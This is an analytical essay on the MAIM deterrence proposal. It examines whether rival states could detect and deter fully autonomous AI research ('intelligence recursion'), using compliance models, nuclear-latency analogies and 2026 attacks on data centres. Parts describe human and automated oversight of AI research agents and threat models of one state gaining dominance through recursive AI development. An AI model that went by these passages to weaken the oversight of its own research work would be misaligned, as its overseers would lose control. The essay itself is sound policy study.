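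A lack of new products is less informative. AI companies already use much of their computing power for internal work, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell whether a company was holding back a model out of caution or using it in secret.

### MAIM's red line

In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues draw the red line at an activity, intelligence recursion, rather than at a number of chips. Only fully autonomous AI research counts as recursion, not the AI-assisted research companies already do.

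Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person would do the work of a million people if the work could be divided perfectly. It probably couldn't be, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Such a speedup could turn a small lead into a large one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. At ten times the usual pace, six months of work would produce five years of ordinary progress. A comment on their article, apparently by one of MAIM's authors, gives this as the reason that attempting a recursion is a bid for dominance, while other kinds of development might not be.

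Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". To identify them, states would rely on spies and also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. These inspections would be modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. Later, AI systems might inspect a data centre by reading its code and commands on site and reporting only whether it was creating a destabilising model. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative, and it would also require both governments to trust the AI inspector.

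Consumer services and advanced research often share the same chips, so a data centre that qualifies for the exemption could lose it within hours without any visible change. The exemption is better suited to services and research housed in separate buildings.

### Automated research as ordinary business

AI companies have good commercial reasons to automate their research. Faster research brings better products to market sooner, and engineers are expensive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work.

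In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

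Anthropic produced the figure by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk. The index also doesn't measure how much automation speeds up progress. If people still do the slowest and most important tasks, an AI that leads a quarter of the work may save much less than a quarter of the time.

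By MAIM's definition, Anthropic had not started an intelligence recursion, which would require something like AL5 throughout the research process. But the difference between AL4 and AL5 is human supervision, which is hard to see from outside and can shrink gradually. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked their actions, and only about 50 of the most serious cases a week went to human reviewers. Staff also oversee the agents by directing them in their daily work. But the company could move towards full autonomy by having staff approve fewer steps, and it would not need to buy more chips to do so.

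Independent evidence from November suggests how much a rival could miss. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

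A rival that counted chips would therefore have missed the acceleration, and one that tested Anthropic's products might have missed it too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the speedup were unreleased, and three of them had finished training between July and October. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said the acceleration appears only when such internal models are counted.

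This strongly supports the fourth premise. A change that any rival would want to know about took place inside a commercial company, for commercial reasons, and left little trace outside. The change was still far short of a recursion. METR found that people remained in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR learned this from internal records, so a rival with good spies might have learned it too.

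### How clear a red line has to be

Wildeford and Delaney argue that deterrence needs a clear red line, and that AI lacks one. AI improves in small steps rather than through an unmistakable event like a missile launch, so a state can advance by "salami slicing", in which no single step seems serious enough to justify a response. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's research leadership rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and it is hard to say when a foreign government should have objected. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival that can watch the work may still be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting system is.

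Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have not said how destructive. No rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people at most tasks) is too vague to serve as a threshold.

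The examples show that vague threats can deter, but keeping a safe distance from the line means giving up more in AI. A government loses little by leaving a foreign power grid alone, while an AI company that stayed well clear of recursion would have to forgo profitable automation as its competitors continued. The company therefore has a reason to go as close to the line as it can, and if the line is vague, it may cross it without knowing. The legal comparison is also weak because a court can hear both sides and then decide what was reasonable, but rival states have no court that both would obey.

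Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that talks can make the line clearer over time. Two governments might agree, for example, that named people must approve every large training run and every new model that joins the research. That would replace an argument about the meaning of "fully autonomous" with a procedure that inspectors could check. The approvals could become a formality, but a company that abolished them would have broken a specific rule. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if talks fail, a government can use early and limited sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. This is riskier, because the rival has to work out which of its many activities provoked the attack.

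Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave states too little time to respond and make it useless as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so neither side can settle the matter. The doubling that METR measured took about a year, which suggests that rivals may have time to notice a recursion approaching, but it does not establish how fast one would proceed once it began. If recursion proves too late a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the same inspections to enforce an earlier one.

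### Arnold's doubts about observation

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism of MAIM's reliance on observation. Arnold thinks governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are easy to measure, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many sites, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods.

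False alarms and missed threats could both do serious harm. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. In his example of a missed threat, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design. Each government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower. If each expects to be attacked whenever it appears close to success, each has a reason to strike first.

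Arnold's main historical example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had cost so much less than comparable American models. DeepSeek had released the model that R1 was built on, with a long technical report, the month before, so the officials' surprise is better evidence of careless observation than of a hidden project. A secret military programme would be harder to follow, but Arnold's example does not show how much harder.

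Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would misread each other anyway, and that inspections and regular talks could reduce the confusion. But MAIM also exempts commercial services, and a state can honour that exemption only if it can recognise them. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM against the charge of creating the problem without showing that states could apply the exemption accurately.

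### Why most alarms could be false

Even good monitoring can produce mostly false alarms if threats are rare. Suppose the world has 100 large AI projects, of which one is a bid for dominance. A monitoring system flags 90% of threats and 10% of harmless projects. On average it flags 0.9 threatening projects and 9.9 of the 99 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged project is a threat is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.9) = 8.3%.

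Eleven of every twelve projects the system flags are not threats. The system is more reliable when it does not flag a project, since such a project has only about a one in 900 chance of being a threat.

| Change to the system | Chance that a flagged project is a threat | Share of threats caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 90% |
| It catches every threat | 9% | 100% |
| It flags only 1% of harmless projects | 48% | 90% |
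| A project must also fail a second, independent test of the same quality | 45% | 81% |
| Inspectors rule out 90 harmless projects beforehand | 50% | 90% |

Catching more threats hardly changes the result, because nearly all alarms come from harmless projects. Cutting false alarms helps far more, as does screening fewer projects, for instance by excluding those with too few chips to attempt a recursion. The second test also helps, but it lets more real threats through.

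A second test is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both count chips, a national cloud service will set off a false alarm in both. Staff-level access would provide very different evidence. Anthropic has said it will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. However, these evaluators are meant to inform the public, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on people an American company had let in.

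*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes several measures, including how research spending is divided between capital and labour and how researchers spend their time. If a laboratory spends more on computing and less on salaries, or its staff spend their days reviewing results instead of producing them, AI is probably doing more of the research. These measures would help inspectors judge how close a project is to recursion, but they would be less useful for judging motive, because the same changes would appear in any company that automated successfully.

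A rival might sabotage a flagged project even if it thought the project was unlikely to be a threat. Suppose a government thinks that being dominated would be 20 times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project. It would then consider sabotage worthwhile whenever it put the chance that the project was a threat above 1 in 21, or about 5%. At 8%, it would sabotage the project despite believing that it was probably harmless.

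The example also assumes that threats are rare, which may be false. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If five of the ten leading projects were heading for one, the same monitoring would be right about 90% of the time. The exemption for commercial work would then be the problem, because the threatening projects would be the leading commercial ones.

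### Daley's argument that better monitoring can make agreement harder

More information about each project would reduce these errors, but the country under inspection has to provide much of it. In August 2026, Daley argued that better monitoring can make a country less willing to provide that information, using his imagined agreement on declaring large training runs as an example.

Inspectors checking such an agreement might ask how many chips a data centre has, how the chips are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. They could work out from a series of these records how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns would show how reliable a country's computing is, and the pattern of use might show which buildings support military work. Inspectors could learn more from the same records with better analysis, especially if they also had satellite images and data on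 power use and hiring. The inspected country therefore also has to consider what its rival will be able to learn in ten years from data it hands over today.

It may therefore restrict access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets. Daley cites the debate over a ban on underground nuclear tests. A country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how practical this was depended on geology, construction and other uncertain details. Opponents of the ban stressed the conditions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

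METR's work at Anthropic shows the conflict between evidence and secrecy on a small scale. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic had invited METR and let it see the material, but a company would presumably show much less to inspectors from a rival state.

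Daley proposes filterability, which means separating proof of compliance from all other information. Engineers would specify in advance what each device could reveal, then test whether repeated questions or outside data could extract more. Inspectors could keep records only for a limited time. Daley reports that researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole monitoring system. No filter can stop an intelligence service from combining inspection results with what it learns elsewhere.

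Daley also wants governments and companies to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing with frequent revisions. Monitoring would also have to detect a forbidden training run while it is under way, because a rival gains little from learning about it after the developer has finished and copied the model.

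Daley identifies a real conflict, but technical advances need not always make it worse. A sealed device that reports only whether a run stayed below a limit could give inspectors more certainty than a visit while revealing fewer secrets. His example is also easier to verify than MAIM's red line, because an inspector can check the size of a training run without knowing who designed it. To detect a recursion, the inspector has to learn whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments, which may require access to instructions, code and internal discussions. Those are among a company's most valuable secrets, so recursion falls deep inside what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

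### Nuclear latency

Governments have faced a similar difficulty with countries that could build a nuclear weapon but have not done so. Nuclear latency is how close such a country is to a bomb, given the plants, material and skills it already has. Japan has its own enrichment and reprocessing technology, and the several tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory are enough for roughly a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure. Other countries mostly tolerate this because inspectors account for the material and Japan relies on the United States for its defence.

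Diplomats have sometimes managed latency by limiting how quickly a country could build a bomb, whatever it intended. They use "breakout time", the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year by capping the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. Iran and its opponents could agree on these limits even if they disagreed about the programme's purpose.

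The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, far above what power reactors need. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but it shows that a state may attack a capability even when the intention behind it is disputed. In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney call the building of nuclear weapons a clear and visible red line. That overstates how clear and visible the line is, since Iran's programme was ambiguous and Iraq hid its enrichment work in the 1980s.

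AI research creates latency too. A company whose AI leads a quarter of its research is closer to a recursion than it was when its AI led 1%, whatever its managers intend. Inspectors can calculate breakout time from the amount of uranium and centrifuge output, but METR, with months of access to one company, could only estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

The two technologies also differ in their last steps. To finish a bomb, a country must do things that no power station needs, such as enriching uranium to weapons grade and shaping it into a weapon's core. It can stop before those steps without losing any electricity. An AI company would take the last steps towards recursion for the same reason it took the earlier ones, which is that each makes research faster or cheaper. Because the commercial pressure continues through those last steps, AI latency lacks the natural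 stopping point that a power programme has.

An agreement could create a stopping point by requiring human approval of experiments and limiting the computing power that AI agents may use for research. As with the limits on Iran's centrifuges, the aim would be to provide more warning without having to determine anyone's intent. Companies would do research somewhat more slowly but could keep selling their existing models.

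## What a threat against an AI project could demand

A threat works only if the government receiving it expects to lose less by obeying than by refusing. A government threatened over its nuclear weapons programme could obey and still keep its power stations running. The argument's fifth premise is that rivals can demand less of an AI project, because its dangerous work is so hard to separate from its profitable work.

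### When a government would obey

Suppose a rival threatens to sabotage a state's AI project unless the state meets some demand. Four quantities matter:

- *c* is the cost of compliance.
- *p* is the chance that the rival successfully sabotages the project if the state refuses.
- *d* is the damage the sabotage would do.
- *V* is what the state would gain from the project if nobody disturbed it.

A state that obeys loses *c*. A state that refuses loses *d* with probability *p* and gains *V* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it ends up with (1 − *p*)*V* − *pd*. It does better by obeying if

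*c* < *pd* − (1 − *p*)*V*.

If *p* is 0.5, *d* is 100 and *V* is 40, the right-hand side is 50 − 20 = 30. The state accepts a demand if its loss from complying is less than 30 and rejects it if the loss is greater.

*V* already includes the gain from the forbidden project, so *c* covers only what else the state gives up, such as income from services it would have to shut down. Counting the project in both would overstate the loss from meeting any demand. *c* also includes humiliation, such as Pakistan's prime minister faced when Henry Kissinger publicly pressed him to give up a reprocessing plant.

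The result depends heavily on *p* and *V*. This table gives the cost below which the state would accept a demand when *d* is 100.

| Gain from an undisturbed project (*V*) | 30% chance of sabotage | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 30 | 72 |
| 100 | No demand accepted | No demand accepted | 60 |
| 400 | No demand accepted | No demand accepted | No demand accepted |

Even if a demand requires no sacrifice, a state will accept it only if the chance of sabotage exceeds *V* ÷ (*V* + *d*). This threshold is 29% when *V* is 40 and 80% when *V* is 400. A government that expects superintelligence to make it supreme will therefore defy any threat that isn't very likely to be carried out.

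*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, gives a reason to expect a high *V*. A country that had widened its lead through automated research could use that lead to interfere with its rivals' projects. But if China's AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, the United States would be unlikely to dominate China.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues for a lower *V* because, in his view, even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop every bomb launched in retaliation. Greater wealth and better weapons would therefore not let the country conquer a nuclear power. The RAND researcher Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubts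 that any single project would bring supremacy, because he expects progress to be gradual and to reach different fields at different times.

Lower stakes make a state more willing to comply, but they also give its rival less reason to attack. If *V* fell from 40 to 20 and the chance of sabotage fell from 50% to 20%, the state would accept a demand only if complying meant losing less than 4.

*Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions that a threat has to meet, including a red line that the threatening state can monitor, and the means and will to carry out the threat. In one of its examples, the United States holds out the possibility of military intervention and severe economic consequences to deter China from attacking Taiwan. China can comply by continuing not to attack, so it gives up nothing it now has. The economist Thomas Schelling argued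 in the 1960s that such threats are more likely to work than threats meant to force somebody to stop or undo something. A demand not to begin fully autonomous AI research resembles the Taiwan case, but a demand to close working data centres would require a state to give up something it already has.

### Five demands compared

The costs in this table are invented, but demands that would interrupt more civilian business have higher costs. The last column applies the limit of 30 from the first example.

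| Demand | Civilian cost | Can the rival see whether the state has obeyed? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all AI | 90 | Largely, because services close and data centres use less power | No |
| Stop frontier training for many years | 50 | Partly, because large training runs need large clusters | No |
| Stop autonomous AI research | 15 | Hardly at all from outside | Yes, if the rival can check |
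| Leave projects unhardened | 5 | Easily for underground buildings, poorly for computer security | Yes, unless the state fears later demands |
| Admit inspectors | 2 | Yes, because a refusal is obvious | Yes, if inspectors learn few secrets |

The state might accept a shorter pause in frontier training, since the first years would probably cost the least. If a one-year pause cost 20, the state would accept it.

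Visibility matters because a rival that cannot tell whether the state has obeyed may attack anyway. Let *q* be the chance of sabotage despite obedience. A state that obeys then expects to lose *c* + *qd*, and the condition becomes

*c* < (*p* − *q*)*d* − (1 − *p*)*V*.

Suppose a rival cannot see inside AI companies and would sabotage even a state that complies with probability *q* = 25%. The limit on the cost the state would accept to comply falls from 30 to 25 − 20 = 5, so it refuses to stop autonomous research, which would cost it 15. If inspectors reduced *q* to 5%, the limit would rise to 25. Stopping the research and admitting the inspectors would together cost 17, so the state might accept both demands even though it refused the first on its own.

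Inspectors cost little money, but they could expose commercial and military secrets. In the example, the package fails if the state values those secrets at more than 8. Vaynman and Volpe would expect many governments to value them that highly.

Leaving a project unhardened, or unprotected against attack, also costs more than it first appears. The owner saves money on construction, but its data centres stay exposed to criminals, spies and other enemies. The rival can also make larger demands later. If the exposure raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.7, the rival could demand anything costing less than 58, instead of 30. A government that expected its rival to use all of this advantage would add the extra 28 to the cost of leaving the project unhardened. The total would then be 33, above the original limit of 30.

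A ban on autonomous AI research compares fairly well in cost with limits on nuclear programs, but violations would be much harder to detect. When Taiwan accepted American limits in the 1970s, inspectors could look for reprocessing equipment and account for its nuclear fuel. The fifth premise therefore holds for demands to stop AI or frontier training, but a narrower demand is more likely to fail because nobody can verify compliance than because it costs too much.

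### The RAND objection

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that MAIM may not deter anybody. They argue that a state that halted its AI development would bear "essentially the same costs" as a victim of sabotage, because both would lose their programmes.

The compliance condition supports them. If halting costs as much as sabotage, *c* equals *d*, and the state obeys only if

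*d* < *pd* − (1 − *p*)*V*.

Moving *pd* to the left and dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives *d* < −*V*, which is impossible if sabotage does harm and the project is worth something. Unless the state is certain of being attacked, it prefers to refuse, because only refusing leaves a chance of keeping the project.

The objection is strongest against a demand to give up AI development altogether. MAIM's red line covers only autonomous research, so a state could comply and keep the rest of its AI industry. But if the sabotage also affects only autonomous research, the damage it does (*d*) shrinks along with the loss from complying (*c*), and the objection applies again. To enforce the narrow demand, rivals must threaten more damage than compliance would cause.

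Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Rivals could begin with minor interference and increase it gradually, reserving their strongest threats for the most dangerous methods, which would give the state a reason to choose safer ones. If the state instead hardened its project against interference, it would have less money for research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more serious. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would carry on regardless if it expected this response.

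Their best point is that the state can change its methods without stopping its research. Moving from autonomous research to research that people direct might delay it only slightly. But the rest of the reply lowers the standard for judging MAIM. The original claim was that no state would dare bid for dominance, and they now count slowing a project or exposing its purpose as success. Gradual escalation raises *d* above the value of the lost programme, but a rival may be less willing to carry out a heavier threat.

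Hendrycks and Khoja also stress that MAIM works by stopping the project, not by punishing the state afterwards. The threat can therefore work with little damage if disruption is almost certain. When *d* is only 10 and *V* is 40, a 50% chance of sabotage cannot secure any demand, while a 90% chance secures demands that would mean a loss of less than 5 for the state. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss Wildeford and Delaney's worry that victims may not know who attacked them, because the project fails either way. That is a good answer if the aim is prevention, but not if the aim is to secure a demand, because a government that blames an engineering fault for a failed training run learns nothing about what its rival wants.

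Mazarr doubts that rivals could make disruption so reliable. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects need enormous data centres, that security at most laboratories is poor, and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. They disagree partly because they are thinking of different targets. Interrupting one project is far easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry, but large companies already spread their work over several sites.

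### The attacker's own losses

Economic entanglement raises the damage from carrying out a threat. If a data centre that trains models also serves banks and hospitals, sabotaging it would hurt them too. Raising *d* from 100 to 160 in the first example would double the limit on acceptable demands from 30 to 60.

But the threatened government also has to believe that its rival would attack. Let *h* be the harm the rival expects from the project, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *L* the rival's own losses from attacking. The rival gains by attacking only if *sh* > *L*. If *h* is 100 and *s* is 0.6, it will accept losses of up to 60. If closer economic ties raise its losses from 40 to 70, it no longer has a good reason to attack, so *p* falls towards zero and the greater damage that an attack would do no longer matters.

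The United States and China could suffer such losses in several ways:

- Shared suppliers. Both depend on chip factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands, so an attack that disrupted these suppliers would hurt the attacker too.
- Third countries. Chinese companies rent much of their AI computing in Malaysia and elsewhere, so an American operation against it might damage a business in a friendly country.
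- Markets. A crash in technology shares would cut American households' spending, including their spending on Chinese goods. The Chinese government also still holds hundreds of billions of dollars of American government bonds.
- Retaliation through trade. After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare earth metals. Some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan ran short of magnets, and the metals became a central issue in that year's trade talks.

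Governments have sometimes held back for reasons like these. John Markoff and Thom Shanker reported in the New York Times in 2009 that American officials had planned a cyberattack on Iraq's financial system before the 2003 invasion. The Bush administration did not approve the plan, because officials feared that the disruption would spread to banks in the Middle East, Europe and perhaps the United States.

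Other attackers have gone ahead, as Russian military hackers did in 2017 when they released malicious software, later called NotPetya, against Ukraine. It spread through companies around the world and also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft. American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. The attackers may not have foreseen how far it would spread, in which case the possible losses could not have restrained them.

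The losses also differ by country. Russia has a weak AI industry and trades little with the United States, so it would lose less than China by attacking an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Trade between the United States and China may therefore weaken their threats against each other without protecting either from a country like Russia. But all the nuclear powers have to consider military retaliation. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country can answer any threat to its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, which limits what anyone can force it to give up.

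China may also prefer not to attack. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage something China hoped to exploit.

### Osirak, Iran's enrichment plants and Bushehr

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. The reactor would not have supplied electricity, so Iraq's economy lost little. The consequences for Israel were modest, since it had no trade with Iraq to lose. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel for a few months.

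Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA inspected the reactor, but Israel did not believe that inspection would keep Iraq from using it for weapons. In the model's terms, *q* was high, because accepting inspectors did not protect the reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein towards a secret and more determined weapons programme. Iraq then concentrated on enrichment, which it could hide. An AI developer might likewise conclude from sabotage that its open, inspected projects were the most dangerous ones to own.

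The attacks on Iran in June 2025 are a better test of whether separability protects civilian industry. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and on 22 June American forces hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attackers did not strike the power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and does not need Iran's enrichment plants. On 19 June an Israeli military spokesman said Israel had struck Bushehr, but the military soon withdrew the statement.

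The attackers could spare the Bushehr reactor because the enrichment plants were elsewhere, but they probably didn't spare it for its economic value. It supplies only about 2% of Iran's electricity, and Israel bombed gas and fuel facilities during the same war. A direct hit could have released large amounts of radioactive material, as the head of the IAEA warned the Security Council on 20 June. It could also have killed Russian staff and contaminated the Gulf, which supplies neighbouring countries with much of their drinking water. Iraq had bombed Bushehr several times in the 1980s, when the reactor was unfinished and held no fuel. Bombing a data centre would not release radioactive material, so civilian data centres could not count on the same protection.

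Iran responded to the strikes by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, not by accepting closer supervision. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also reduced what outsiders knew about it. By the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

### Drone strikes on data centres in 2026

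On 1 March 2026, during that second war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

Amazon divides each computing region into zones with separate power, cooling and network connections, so that customers can keep operating if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the Emirati region's three zones, and fire-suppression systems added water damage. Delivery, payment and data companies and several large banks reported disruptions, although The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) cautions that the damage may not have caused the banks'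 problems.

Amazon at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that some customers will never get their data back. A physical attack on a data centre can therefore do lasting harm to customers who have no part in the dispute.

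Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. An American contractor told DefenseScoop that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that other data from military contractors might have been at the damaged sites. If Iran's stated reason was sincere, mixing military and commercial work made a civilian building a target. MAIM's exemption for data centres that only serve consumers would not cover a site that does both.

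The strikes are poor evidence about what a threat could achieve. Iran was already at war, so it had less to lose by attacking, and it made no demand about AI development that Amazon or Washington could have met. Most of the disruption fell on the Gulf countries and their businesses, although Iran's main enemies were the United States and Israel. The damage was tiny compared with the roughly $220 billion that Amazon expected to invest in 2026. The sites were also close to Iran, so their destruction does little to resolve Mazarr's doubts about attacks on the American or Chinese homeland.

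### Protecting AI projects against threats

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to build an AI industry that could survive an attack and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, without trying to change the pace of AI development.

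Mazarr proposes something similar under the name "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other more closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its data centres. He argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, which stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike. Under MAIM, each side has to stay vulnerable to such a strike.

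Such protection would reduce what a country could demand with any threat. If it lowered *p* from 0.5 to 0.35 in the first example, the limit would fall from 30 to 9. If it also reduced *d* from 100 to 60, the threatened state would reject every demand. Both countries would be safer from sabotage, but neither could use the threat of it to stop the other from starting autonomous AI research.

Whether that trade is worth making depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. If Mazarr is right that it will come in many small steps, each country will have time to respond to the other's progress, and losing the threat of sabotage matters little. If autonomous research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, a rival that had given up its means of sabotage might have no other way to stop the leader. Governments may not get to choose, however, because the owners of data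 centres already have good reasons to protect them from drones, criminals and spies.
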